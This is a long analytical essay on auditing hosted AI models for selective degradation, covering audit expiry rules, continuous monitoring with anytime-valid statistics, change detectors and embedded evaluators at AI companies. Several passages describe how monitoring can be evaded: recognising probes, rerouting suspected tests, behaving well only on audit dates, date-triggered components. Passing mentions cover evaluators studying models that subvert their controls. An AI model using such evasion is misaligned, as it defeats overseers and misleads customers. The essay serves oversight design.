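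The three causes may not explain the whole decline. Laurenzo dates its start to late February, before the first of them. Cherny mentioned another change from early February, "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason, but Anthropic did not list it as a cause. Outside measurements don't settle the question either. The security firm TrustedSec told Forbes that it had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence of how one tool changed over time.

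The episode also shows a gap in the Model M claim. Reference R runs at the same effort setting as Model M, so if the provider lowered the default, both would get worse together and the outcome statement could remain true. The auditor should record the default effort in each tier and treat the conclusion as no longer applying if that default is lowered.

### The version that METR tested

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That is 78 days, longer than the interval between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. An auditor who needed that long could easily find a different product on the market by the time they finished. The changes are harder to follow because METR's report calls unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, while Anthropic uses other codenames internally, as METR explains in a quotation in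 The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3 and that METR tested "Model 3 Early", the early version that was reportedly stronger on AI research. Help Net Security reports only that METR tested "the underlying model" before release. Both accounts can be true if the early version and the product share most of their training, but then "the underlying model" is too vague for an audit report. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, METR's findings refer to "[Claude Mythos 5.2]". The bracketed name presumably replaces a codename, and a reader could easily think the findings are about the product.

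Whether this matters depends on the claim. METR thought it unlikely that the version it tested could fully automate Anthropic's AI research. If the released model is weaker, that reassurance still applies, perhaps more strongly. But an assurance that the tested version was not degraded would not carry over to a weaker release. METR also reported that the early version solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each worth about a month of unpublished academic work. Customers who took this as a description of Fable 5.2 might expect more help than they would get.

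A conclusion about a model's danger can extend to weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and expressly excludes Mythos Preview. That boundary is sensible for catastrophic risk, but an auditor of Model M could not extend a conclusion about degradation to "any less capable version", because a loss of capability may be exactly what customers are worried about.

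METR's conclusions are otherwise good examples of precise dating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from "July 15th models" were low. Readers can see from the date that the conclusion was already 113 days old, so they would not mistake it for a verdict on Fable 5.2, which came out four days after the review. But they could not check all of the reasoning behind METR's wider work at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An auditor of Model M could accept redactions in the evidence, but not in the version, the date or the conditions on which the conclusion depends.

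### Reports at a date and over a period

When accountants report on service organisations, such as payroll firms and data centres, they already distinguish conclusions about a single date from conclusions about a period. Under ISAE 3402, the IAASB's standard for these reports, a type 1 report covers the design of an organisation's controls at a stated date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six to twelve months.

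The Model M claim resembles a type 1 report because all its statements concern one day. A provider could pass by removing a restriction on 30 January and restoring it on 1 February. A conclusion covering a period would close that loophole, and one for March and April 2026 could have included all three causes of the Claude Code decline.

An opinion covering a whole period would have to avoid averages. If a fault lowered the success rate by 20 points for 4 days in a 90-day quarter, the quarterly average would fall by only 0.9 points, well within the 5-point tolerance. The criteria should therefore apply the tolerance to every configuration in service. The auditor would also have to gather evidence throughout the period. A test on one random day each month has only about a 13% chance of falling during a particular four-day fault, so the auditor would need the provider's change log to learn which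 configurations existed and would have to rerun the ones that mattered, which is possible only if the provider archives them.

A period report can also be out of date when it is published. A report on July to September that came out in mid-November would describe Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 just after Fable 5.2 had replaced them. Its findings on the provider's controls are the most likely to remain useful. If nobody could add a component without approval and a record during two successive releases, that is some evidence about the third, whereas test scores for old weights are little evidence about new ones. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) makes a related argument about misalignment, that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release. For degradation, an auditor would still need to test each major version, because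 a company with excellent controls can approve a restriction.

### Events after the audit date

An auditor might test Model M on 31 January and sign the report on 28 February. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to consider relevant events up to the signature. After that, the auditor has no duty to keep looking for such events, but must respond appropriately to new facts that might have changed the report.

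Financial auditors ask whether an event after the reporting date reveals something about conditions on that date or reflects a new condition. If an engineer discovers on 10 February that a steering vector has been running since December, the statement about January was wrong and the auditor's conclusion must change. If the provider first installs the vector on 10 February, the statement remains true, but the auditor should still insist on telling readers about the change, because a clean report that omitted a change made before it was signed would mislead most of them.

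Some events are hard to classify. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for accelerating AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic announced the next day that it had met the threshold, in an update to its S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the American public). It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Expectations rarely form overnight, so an auditor who had signed off the first judgement would have wanted to know what the company already expected on release day.

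Service organisations often cover the gap between reports with a bridge letter, in which management tells customers that it knows of no material change to its controls since the last report. The letter usually covers about three months and carries no assurance from the auditor. It suits AI badly because three months is longer than either interval between the Fable releases, and because management may not know that something has gone wrong. Anthropic could have honestly denied any fault in Claude Code in early April 2026, while the idle-session bug was still active. A letter that listed every change to the serving stack, whether or not management thought it material, would be much more useful, and the auditor could later check the list against the logs.

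If an issued report turns out to have been wrong, the auditor should ask the provider to tell everyone who received it, and should act to stop people relying on it if the provider refuses. Auditors of AI systems should withdraw only reports that were wrong on their own date, and treat those outdated by a later update as expired, since they may have been right when issued. If auditors withdrew reports after every update, customers would soon stop treating a withdrawal as a warning.

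In May 2026, METR published two reviews of part of Anthropic's February risk report, one of the existing text and one that allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) promised a further review if the final text included changes that materially affected its opinions. An auditor of Model M would have to make a similar promise about changes to the system.

### A simple ageing model

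Readers can respond to changes they hear about, so undisclosed changes matter most for how far to trust an old report. Let *D* be the average number of days between undisclosed changes that are relevant to the claim, and suppose that they arrive at a constant rate. In a short interval of *s* days, the chance of no change is about 1 − *s*/*D*. Multiplying these chances over *t* days gives the chance that none has occurred since the audit:

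> *S*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*D*)

With an average of 70 days, that chance is about 65% after 30 days and 28% after 90. The result depends heavily on the average.

| Days since the audit | Average of 21 days | Average of 70 days | Average of 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72% | 90% | 97% |
| 30 | 24% | 65% | 86% |
| 90 | 1% | 28% | 64% |
| 180 | Under 1% | 8% | 41% |

The 70-day figure is only an illustration. It is close to the 84 and 69 days between Fable releases, but providers announce releases, so those intervals don't measure undisclosed changes. Even for releases, under a constant rate, two such intervals are compatible with a true average anywhere from about 27 to 630 days. The three causes of the Claude Code decline began 22 and 21 days apart, which suggests a much faster rate, but people studied that period because performance declined, so it may not be typical. An auditor could estimate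 how often the system changes much better from the provider's change log.

A relevant change doesn't necessarily make the claim false. If one change in ten breaches the claim, a breach occurs every 700 days on average, and the chance of no breach within 90 days is about 88%. The audit itself may also be mistaken, so a customer who was 95% confident after the report would be about 84% confident three months later (0.95 × 0.88). This slightly overstates the decline, because providers also repair breaches, as Anthropic did in June.

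The constant rate is doubtful. Releases look more regular than it implies, because under a constant rate a system unchanged for 80 days is no more likely to change tomorrow than one that changed yesterday. If releases are more regular, a report issued just after one should last longer than a report issued two months later. Changes also cluster, because a launch brings new classifiers, prompts and bug fixes together, and complaints lead to more fixes. The rate may also be rising. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Faster improvement doesn't necessarily mean more frequent changes, but it probably doesn't mean fewer.

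A model based on the average rate of past changes is least reliable if the provider waits for the auditor to leave before changing the system. The chance of a change would then jump right after the audit, and no average from earlier months would predict that.

### Expiry by date, version and trigger

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and that findings should come with explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. They would combine periodic deep assessments of what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated checks of whatever changes fastest. For Model M, this could mean examining the provider's change controls once a year, repeating the outcome tests for each new set of weights, and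 running automated checks on prompts and settings.

A date alone is the simplest expiry rule and the easiest to understand, but a report with three months to run could be wrong the next morning. Expiry by version deals with new weights but would have missed everything that went wrong with Claude Code. Triggers can cover the rest of the serving stack, but they work only if someone notices and reports them. A combination seems best, and the auditor could write it into the report:

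> This conclusion applies to Model M in the configuration of 31 January 2027, identified by the hashes in the appendix. It expires on 30 April 2027, or earlier if the provider (1) deploys new weights for Model M; (2) changes a system prompt, classifier, routing rule, default effort setting or tool harness that can affect a listed topic in a listed tier, unless we have reviewed the change and confirmed the conclusion; or (3) learns of any fault that lowered performance on a listed topic by more than 5 points. The provider must notify us of any such event within two working days. We will show the status of this report on a public page.

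The second trigger depends on the kind of change, not on whether the provider expects harm. Anthropic's 25-word limit had passed its internal tests, so a rule limited to changes the provider thought harmful would not have covered it. However, the trigger could apply every few days. If each change ended the conclusion, the report would be nearly worthless, and a provider might delay useful repairs to keep the conclusion in force.

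The auditor can avoid this by reviewing small changes one at a time. For a new prompt, that might mean running a few hundred paired tasks on the topics it could affect, then confirming the conclusion with a new date. The Mythos 5.2 system card already updates Anthropic's alignment argument in this way, by identifying which of its claims the new model weakens. Mowshowitz likes the format but worries that the company will dismiss each marginal change and keep relying on an argument that is no longer credible. Small losses in performance can build up in the same way. Five prompt changes that each lower performance by 2 points would all pass a 5-point test against the previous configuration, though together they would lower it by 10. The auditor should therefore compare every new configuration with Reference R, not just with the last one that passed.

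New weights require more work. Reference R shares most of Model M's training, so the provider would have to build a new reference, and the auditor would have to repeat the outcome tests. At the pace of the Fable releases, that would happen nearly five times a year. The full set of fifteen comparisons takes about 28,000 tasks, so Model M would have to attempt more than 130,000 a year. Few providers would pay for this voluntarily, so an auditor might run the full set once a year and test only the highest-risk topics at other releases. The conclusion on the remaining topics would then have to expire.

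### Frozen deployments

Some customers can avoid most of this by using a system that does not change. A company could run a fixed copy of a model on its own servers, with its own prompts and tools, and compare the copy's hash with the one in the report. The conclusion would then apply for as long as the company used that copy, if the auditor examined that configuration rather than the provider's hosted service.

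Fixing a model version through an API is weaker protection, because the provider may hold the weights constant while still changing the classifiers, the routing or the default effort. A customer who wants a frozen service should ask the provider to list the components it has promised not to change, and the auditor's conclusion should cover only those.

A customer who freezes a system keeps its faults along with its good behaviour, so a copy of Claude Code frozen on 1 April 2026 would still have the idle-session bug. The customer also misses security repairs, and the provider may eventually withdraw the version. A frozen system can also change its behaviour after the audit without any change to its files, because a component could read the date and activate later. The auditor can test for this by setting the system's clock forward, which is easy on a private copy but usually impossible on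 a hosted service without the provider's help.

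## Continuous monitoring as a complement or a replacement

Most of the expiry terms proposed for Model M depend on the provider noticing a change and reporting it honestly. An auditor who keeps testing the live service after the audit can find some changes without relying on the provider. Brundage and colleagues ask for "living assessments, not stale PDFs", and if continuous testing worked well enough, customers might reasonably question whether they still need a fixed audit report.

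### From probes to a public status

A monitoring system for Model M would send test tasks, or probes, to the live service every day. The probes would cover the five listed topics in each tier, plus a control topic that nobody has a reason to restrict, such as translation. A program has to grade the answers, so most probes would be short tasks with answers it can check.

The auditor needs both a fixed and a rotating set of probes. With a fixed set, a lower score can't come from harder questions, but the tasks may leak into training data or the provider may learn to recognise them. A rotating set, with new tasks every week, is harder to prepare for, but a difficult batch could look like degradation. Running each new batch on Reference R first would show whether it is harder than earlier ones. If Model M's score later falls on new tasks but holds steady on the fixed ones, the provider may be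 treating the fixed ones differently.

The baseline is the success rate the auditor measured in the audit, say 80% on accelerator design. It should stay fixed until the next audit so that small losses can't build up unnoticed.

A statistical test updates after every probe and raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the score has fallen. The auditor first checks the monitoring equipment, because a broken grader or an expired account can also lower the score. Next, the auditor runs fresh tasks on Model M and Reference R side by side and checks the score on the control topic. A similar fall on that topic suggests a general fault, such as an overloaded server. If the loss is confined to accelerator design, the auditor asks for the change log and looks up which components acted on the failed probes.

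Customers would see a public status for each topic: current, under investigation, suspended or expired. The auditor should publish "under investigation" only after confirming the loss on fresh tasks, since a false alarm could drive customers away from an honest provider. If the auditor has not resolved the matter within a set period, perhaps ten working days, the status should change to "suspended". Otherwise a provider could benefit from answering questions slowly.

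### Why a daily test needs different statistics

An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate is meant to be used once. If the auditor runs it on new data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is about 79%. Retesting all the data collected so far is better, but testing ten times as the sample grows still raises the error rate from 5% to about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Even with a stricter daily threshold of 1 in 1,000, Model M's fifteen comparisons would produce between five and six false alarms a year.

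Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate no matter how often the auditor checks the results or when the auditor stops. Zhou and colleagues describe them as betting. Suppose the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the success rate has fallen from 80% to 75%. After each probe, the auditor multiplies the stake by a likelihood ratio, the probability of that result at 75% divided by its probability at 80%. A success multiplies the stake by 0.75 ÷ 0.80 = 0.9375, and a failure multiplies it by 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 1.25.

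If the rate is still 80%, the expected multiplier is

> 0.8 × 0.9375 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1

so the bet is fair. In a fair game that starts with a stake of 1, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. An alarm set at 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever being false, even if the auditor checks after every probe. Across all fifteen comparisons the chance is at most 1.5%.

If the rate has really fallen to 75%, the natural logarithm of the stake grows on average by

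> 0.75 × ln 0.9375 + 0.25 × ln 1.25 ≈ 0.00738

per probe. The alarm needs ln 1,000, which is about 6.91, and 6.91 ÷ 0.00738 is about 936. The stake usually overshoots the threshold slightly, so the average is nearer 940 probes, or five days at 200 a day. The delay depends heavily on the size of the fall. In this table, the auditor has tuned each test to the fall in its row.

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Average probes before the alarm | Days at 200 a day |
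|---|---|---|
| 78% | 5,700 | 28 |
| 77% | 2,550 | 13 |
| 75% | 940 | 5 |
| 70% | 250 | Just over 1 |

For four days in April 2026, Claude Code included an instruction from Anthropic to write shorter answers, which lowered scores on one set of evaluations by about 3%. If that means 3 percentage points, a monitor sending 200 probes a day would probably have missed the drop. Detecting it within four days would have taken roughly 640 probes a day.

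The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the baseline exactly. An estimate from 790 tasks has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the true rate had been 78.5% all along, the chance of a false alarm would be about 7%, some seventy times the intended limit. The auditor can avoid needing a known baseline by running Reference R on the same tasks and betting only on those where the two systems disagree. If they disagree on 10% of tasks and Model M is 5 points worse, the alarm comes after about 540 tasks on each system. The total amount of testing is similar.

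The simple bet also works badly when the fall comes late, because the stake shrinks while the service is healthy. After 90 quiet days, it would be so small that a fall to 75% would take about another 90 days to trigger the alarm. Zhou and colleagues deal with late falls by dividing the stake among many possible starting dates. An auditor could place a separate bet for each day of the year, each with 1/365 of the stake. A fall on any day would then trigger the alarm after an average of at most about 1,750 probes. This would take nine days instead of five, but the 0.1% limit would cover the whole year.

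Their method also lets the auditor choose the next topic based on earlier results, which would invalidate most ordinary tests. They tried it on hard science questions, with simulated weaknesses in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could confirm it in as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often missed the weakness and passed the system. The authors warn that people may mistake such a pass for evidence that the system is robust.

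They also prove that this kind of audit can raise an alarm at any time but can't give meaningful reassurance until the auditor has used up a testing budget set in advance. Customers therefore learn very little from a monitor that raises no alarms in its first week. Because the experiments looked for weaknesses affecting at least 5% of inputs, they offer little guidance on a restriction as narrow as the one in June.

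### Detecting a change instead of a loss

Measuring a small loss in accuracy takes hundreds of probes because a slightly degraded model still gets most answers right, but it can take far less work to detect that the model has changed.

Some APIs return the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of fine-tuning by tracking these probabilities over time, but many APIs don't return them. According to the paper, most APIs get little outside monitoring because earlier methods cost too much.

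*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects model changes using only the text of the answers. It searches for "border inputs", prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between possible next tokens. When the provider sets randomness low, even a tiny change to the model can noticeably shift how often each token appears. In laboratory tests, B3IT was about as accurate as methods that use token probabilities, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

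Both methods compare a service with its own past, but an auditor with an authentic copy of the model can compare the service with that copy instead. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that makes this comparison. The test avoids recognisable patterns of queries because providers may reroute requests when they suspect testing. The paper reports that, with a limited number of queries, the test detected compressed, fine-tuned and substituted models better than earlier methods did.

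*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for the many legitimate ways honest providers serve the same model. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services tried. It also detected when another model replaced the advertised one 10% of the time, using a few hundred requests costing cents. If the substitute's success rate were 20 points lower, the overall rate would fall by only 2 points, and the betting test would need about 5,700 probes to detect the substitution.

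Because these detectors are so sensitive, a change they detect may not matter. A single step of fine-tuning could be harmless or even an improvement. The detectors could also miss selective degradation if they used general prompts, because a steering vector used only for accelerator design would never activate on them. The auditor would have to find border inputs on each listed topic, and these experiments don't show how well that works for a hidden restriction. Comparison with an authentic copy is easiest for open models, whose weights anyone can download. For Model M, the provider would have to supply the copy.

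An auditor could use an inexpensive change detector to decide when to run the more costly quality test. The auditor could also use it to check the provider's honesty. If the detector shows that the model has changed and the provider has sent no change notice, either the provider's controls have failed or someone knew about the change and didn't report it.

### Logs and proofs

Change notices are the simplest help a provider can give, but the auditor can ask for stronger evidence in the form of a tamper-evident log of configurations. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, and the provider sends the latest hash to the auditor every day. If somebody later edits an old entry, the log no longer matches the hashes the auditor holds. The provider could still write a false entry or leave one out, but the auditor can reduce that risk by choosing some past probes and asking which logged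 configuration handled them.

A provider could go further and prove which model answered. A secure chip could sign a record of the software and weights it loaded, though the auditor would then have to trust the chip's maker. The provider could instead supply a cryptographic proof that a given answer came from a given input and a fixed set of weights. Either method could have exposed a switch between two checkpoints sold under one name, like the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. But these methods don't rule out a hidden instruction in the prompt unless the proof also covers everything the model received, and prompt modification was one of the methods Anthropic listed in June.

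Producing a cryptographic proof of an answer takes far more computation than generating the answer, so a provider is unlikely to produce one for every request. It could instead commit to a fingerprint of every answer and its full input, then prove only a sample that the auditor picks afterwards. Cheating on many answers would be risky because the provider wouldn't know in advance which ones it would have to prove.

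### Evaluators inside the companies

Logs record what a company's systems did, but an evaluator working on site can also ask why. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same that month. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

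Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

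Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, also raised questions about independence. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), include independence and rule out holding equity in the company under evaluation.

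That update, published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest access tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

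OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors with different tasks and terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate assessment of its monitoring.
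- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study the insides of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right, since employees don't normally need the company to choose which colleagues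 they talk to.

One of Apollo's terms would suit an auditor of Model M, with some changes. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The attestation resembles a written representation in an assurance engagement, and the prospect of a public refusal gives the company a reason to provide it. But an auditor of Model M couldn't let the provider choose the interviewees, because the provider might leave out the engineer who built a hidden component.

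These projects are mostly about dangerous or misaligned models, and none has selective degradation as its stated subject. A team that may not see customer data also couldn't easily check whether a company treats some customers worse. Still, the arrangement would suit the conduct statement. Anthropic documented the June safeguard internally during development, so an embedded auditor with the right access could have found it before any customer encountered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about safety, that tests of the final version miss what happens earlier in development and how the company's own controls work.

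On-site access doesn't guarantee that evaluators will understand what they find. When METR staff and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their report as saying the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An auditor of a whole serving stack would have the same problem every week. Long-term access also creates security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "access persistence" among seven categories of risk and recommends time limits on access, which are hard to combine with continuous monitoring.

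### Continuous auditing in accounting

Accountants have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, when companies moved their records onto computers and annual checks of paper began to seem slow. In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications*, Groomer and Murthy (1989) proposed embedded audit modules, which are software inside the client's system that captures transactions that meet the auditor's conditions. In *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*, Vasarhelyi and Halper (1991) described a system at AT&T Bell Laboratories that compared measurements from a large billing system with expected values and raised alarms when they differed. The probes, baseline and alarm for Model M work in much the same way.

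The comparison is weaker on what counts as an error. Software can recognise a wrong bill by checking it against the price the customer agreed to. A disappointing answer about accelerator design may be an ordinary mistake, so a monitor can identify degradation only from many answers together. Configuration logs are much closer to the accountants' case, because an unapproved component is wrong by definition and a program can flag it immediately.

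Accountants also learned to separate continuous monitoring, which management does to run the business, from continuous auditing, which an independent auditor does to reach a conclusion about it. If the provider relies on the auditor's alarms to catch its own bugs, the auditor becomes one of the provider's controls. At the next audit, the auditor would be judging their own work when assessing whether those controls work. The provider should therefore run its own monitoring, and the auditor should test that system and keep a separate set of probes. A different firm could run the auditor's probes, at some extra cost.

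### Could monitoring replace the audit?

One argument for replacing periodic audits with continuous monitoring is that audit evidence goes out of date. At the pace of the Fable releases, an annual report would soon describe a product that customers can no longer buy. A test on one day a year would have had only about a 4% chance of falling within the 15 days of Claude Code's idle-session bug. Monitoring also makes it harder for a provider to pass by behaving well only on the audit date, because the provider would have to behave well, or recognise the probes, all year.

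The best argument against replacing audits with continuous monitoring is that a monitor comparing a service with its own past can't detect degradation that was there from the start. Anthropic trained its limits on AI research into Fable 5.2 before releasing it, so a monitor started on release day would have recorded a steady score and raised no alarm. The June safeguard was also present from launch, and such a monitor would have used the weakened answers as its baseline. It might have detected the change when Anthropic altered the safeguard two days later, but customers would have learned only then that the earlier answers had been different.

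A monitor could reveal a loss present from the start by comparing Model M with Reference R every day. This works only if someone has audited how the provider built Reference R, at least once for each new set of weights.

Coverage is a second weakness. A monitor probes only the listed topics, and its short tasks would miss a loss in projects that last for days. Longer probes would be very expensive. If each cost $50, running 200 a day would cost $3.65 million a year for a single comparison. One-off audits have gaps in coverage too, but an auditor reading the component inventory can notice a restriction on a topic nobody thought to test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says it is very difficult to make sure that results are useful evidence about settings researchers did not test.

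Continuous monitoring can date a drop in performance to within about a week, so the auditor knows which part of the change log to read. Like a single round of tests, it can't establish whether the drop was intentional.

The provider may also recognize the probes, because hundreds of short, gradable questions a day from a few accounts don't look like normal customer use. The auditor could spread the probes over many accounts, hide them in ordinary sessions, or recruit real customers, especially AI developers, to send a few each. Even so, the provider has more opportunity to learn the pattern of the probes during a year of monitoring than during a single unannounced test.

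These objections mostly limit what monitoring can support on its own. They don't make it less useful after an audit, when the auditor has already examined the starting point and mainly needs to know whether it has changed.

### Three designs compared

The table compares three ways to cover Model M for a year. The monitor in the second design sends 200 probes a day for each of the fifteen comparisons. The third design begins with a full audit, then monitors only the three riskiest comparisons at the same rate and runs change detectors on the rest. It also allows for five triggered re-audits, each covering one topic in all three tiers. The counts include only tasks that Model M attempts, so running Reference R alongside would roughly double them.

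| Design | Tasks a year | Typical delay in finding a lasting 5-point fall | What the auditor could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit a year | 28,000 | Six months on average | Reasonable assurance on outcomes and limited assurance on conduct, at one date |
| Monitoring alone | 1.1 million | About nine days | A statement that no large fall from the starting level was found on the probed topics, with nothing on conduct |
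| Baseline audit, monitoring and triggered re-audits | 275,000 | About nine days on the three riskiest comparisons; elsewhere, when a detector or notice prompts a test, or at the next audit | The same dated conclusions as an annual audit, with a status that shows whether they still apply |

At an assumed 10 cents a task, the tests would cost about $2,800, $110,000 and $27,500. For short tasks, these sums are small compared with the cost of the auditors' time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their lowest level of audit costs $300,000 or more. Monitoring alone could therefore be the cheapest design overall, because it needs few staff until an alarm sounds. Spreading 200 probes a day across all fifteen comparisons would be even cheaper, but the simple test would then take about ten weeks to find a 5-point fall. The provider might have released another model by then.

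Monitoring alone makes sense for a consumer group or a large customer that has no access to the provider and wants early warning. The group or customer could publish its results as findings, as in an agreed-upon procedures engagement. A frozen deployment leaves little to monitor, so an annual audit alone makes sense there.

For a hosted product that changes every few weeks, the third design is the best of the three. Its cost is hard to predict because the number of re-audits depends on how often the provider changes the system. The parties should agree in advance who pays for them. If the provider pays for each re-audit, it may press the auditor to dismiss alarms. If the auditor receives a fixed annual fee, it saves money by dismissing them. A reserve that the provider funds at the start, and that the auditor can spend only on re-audits, would reduce both incentives.
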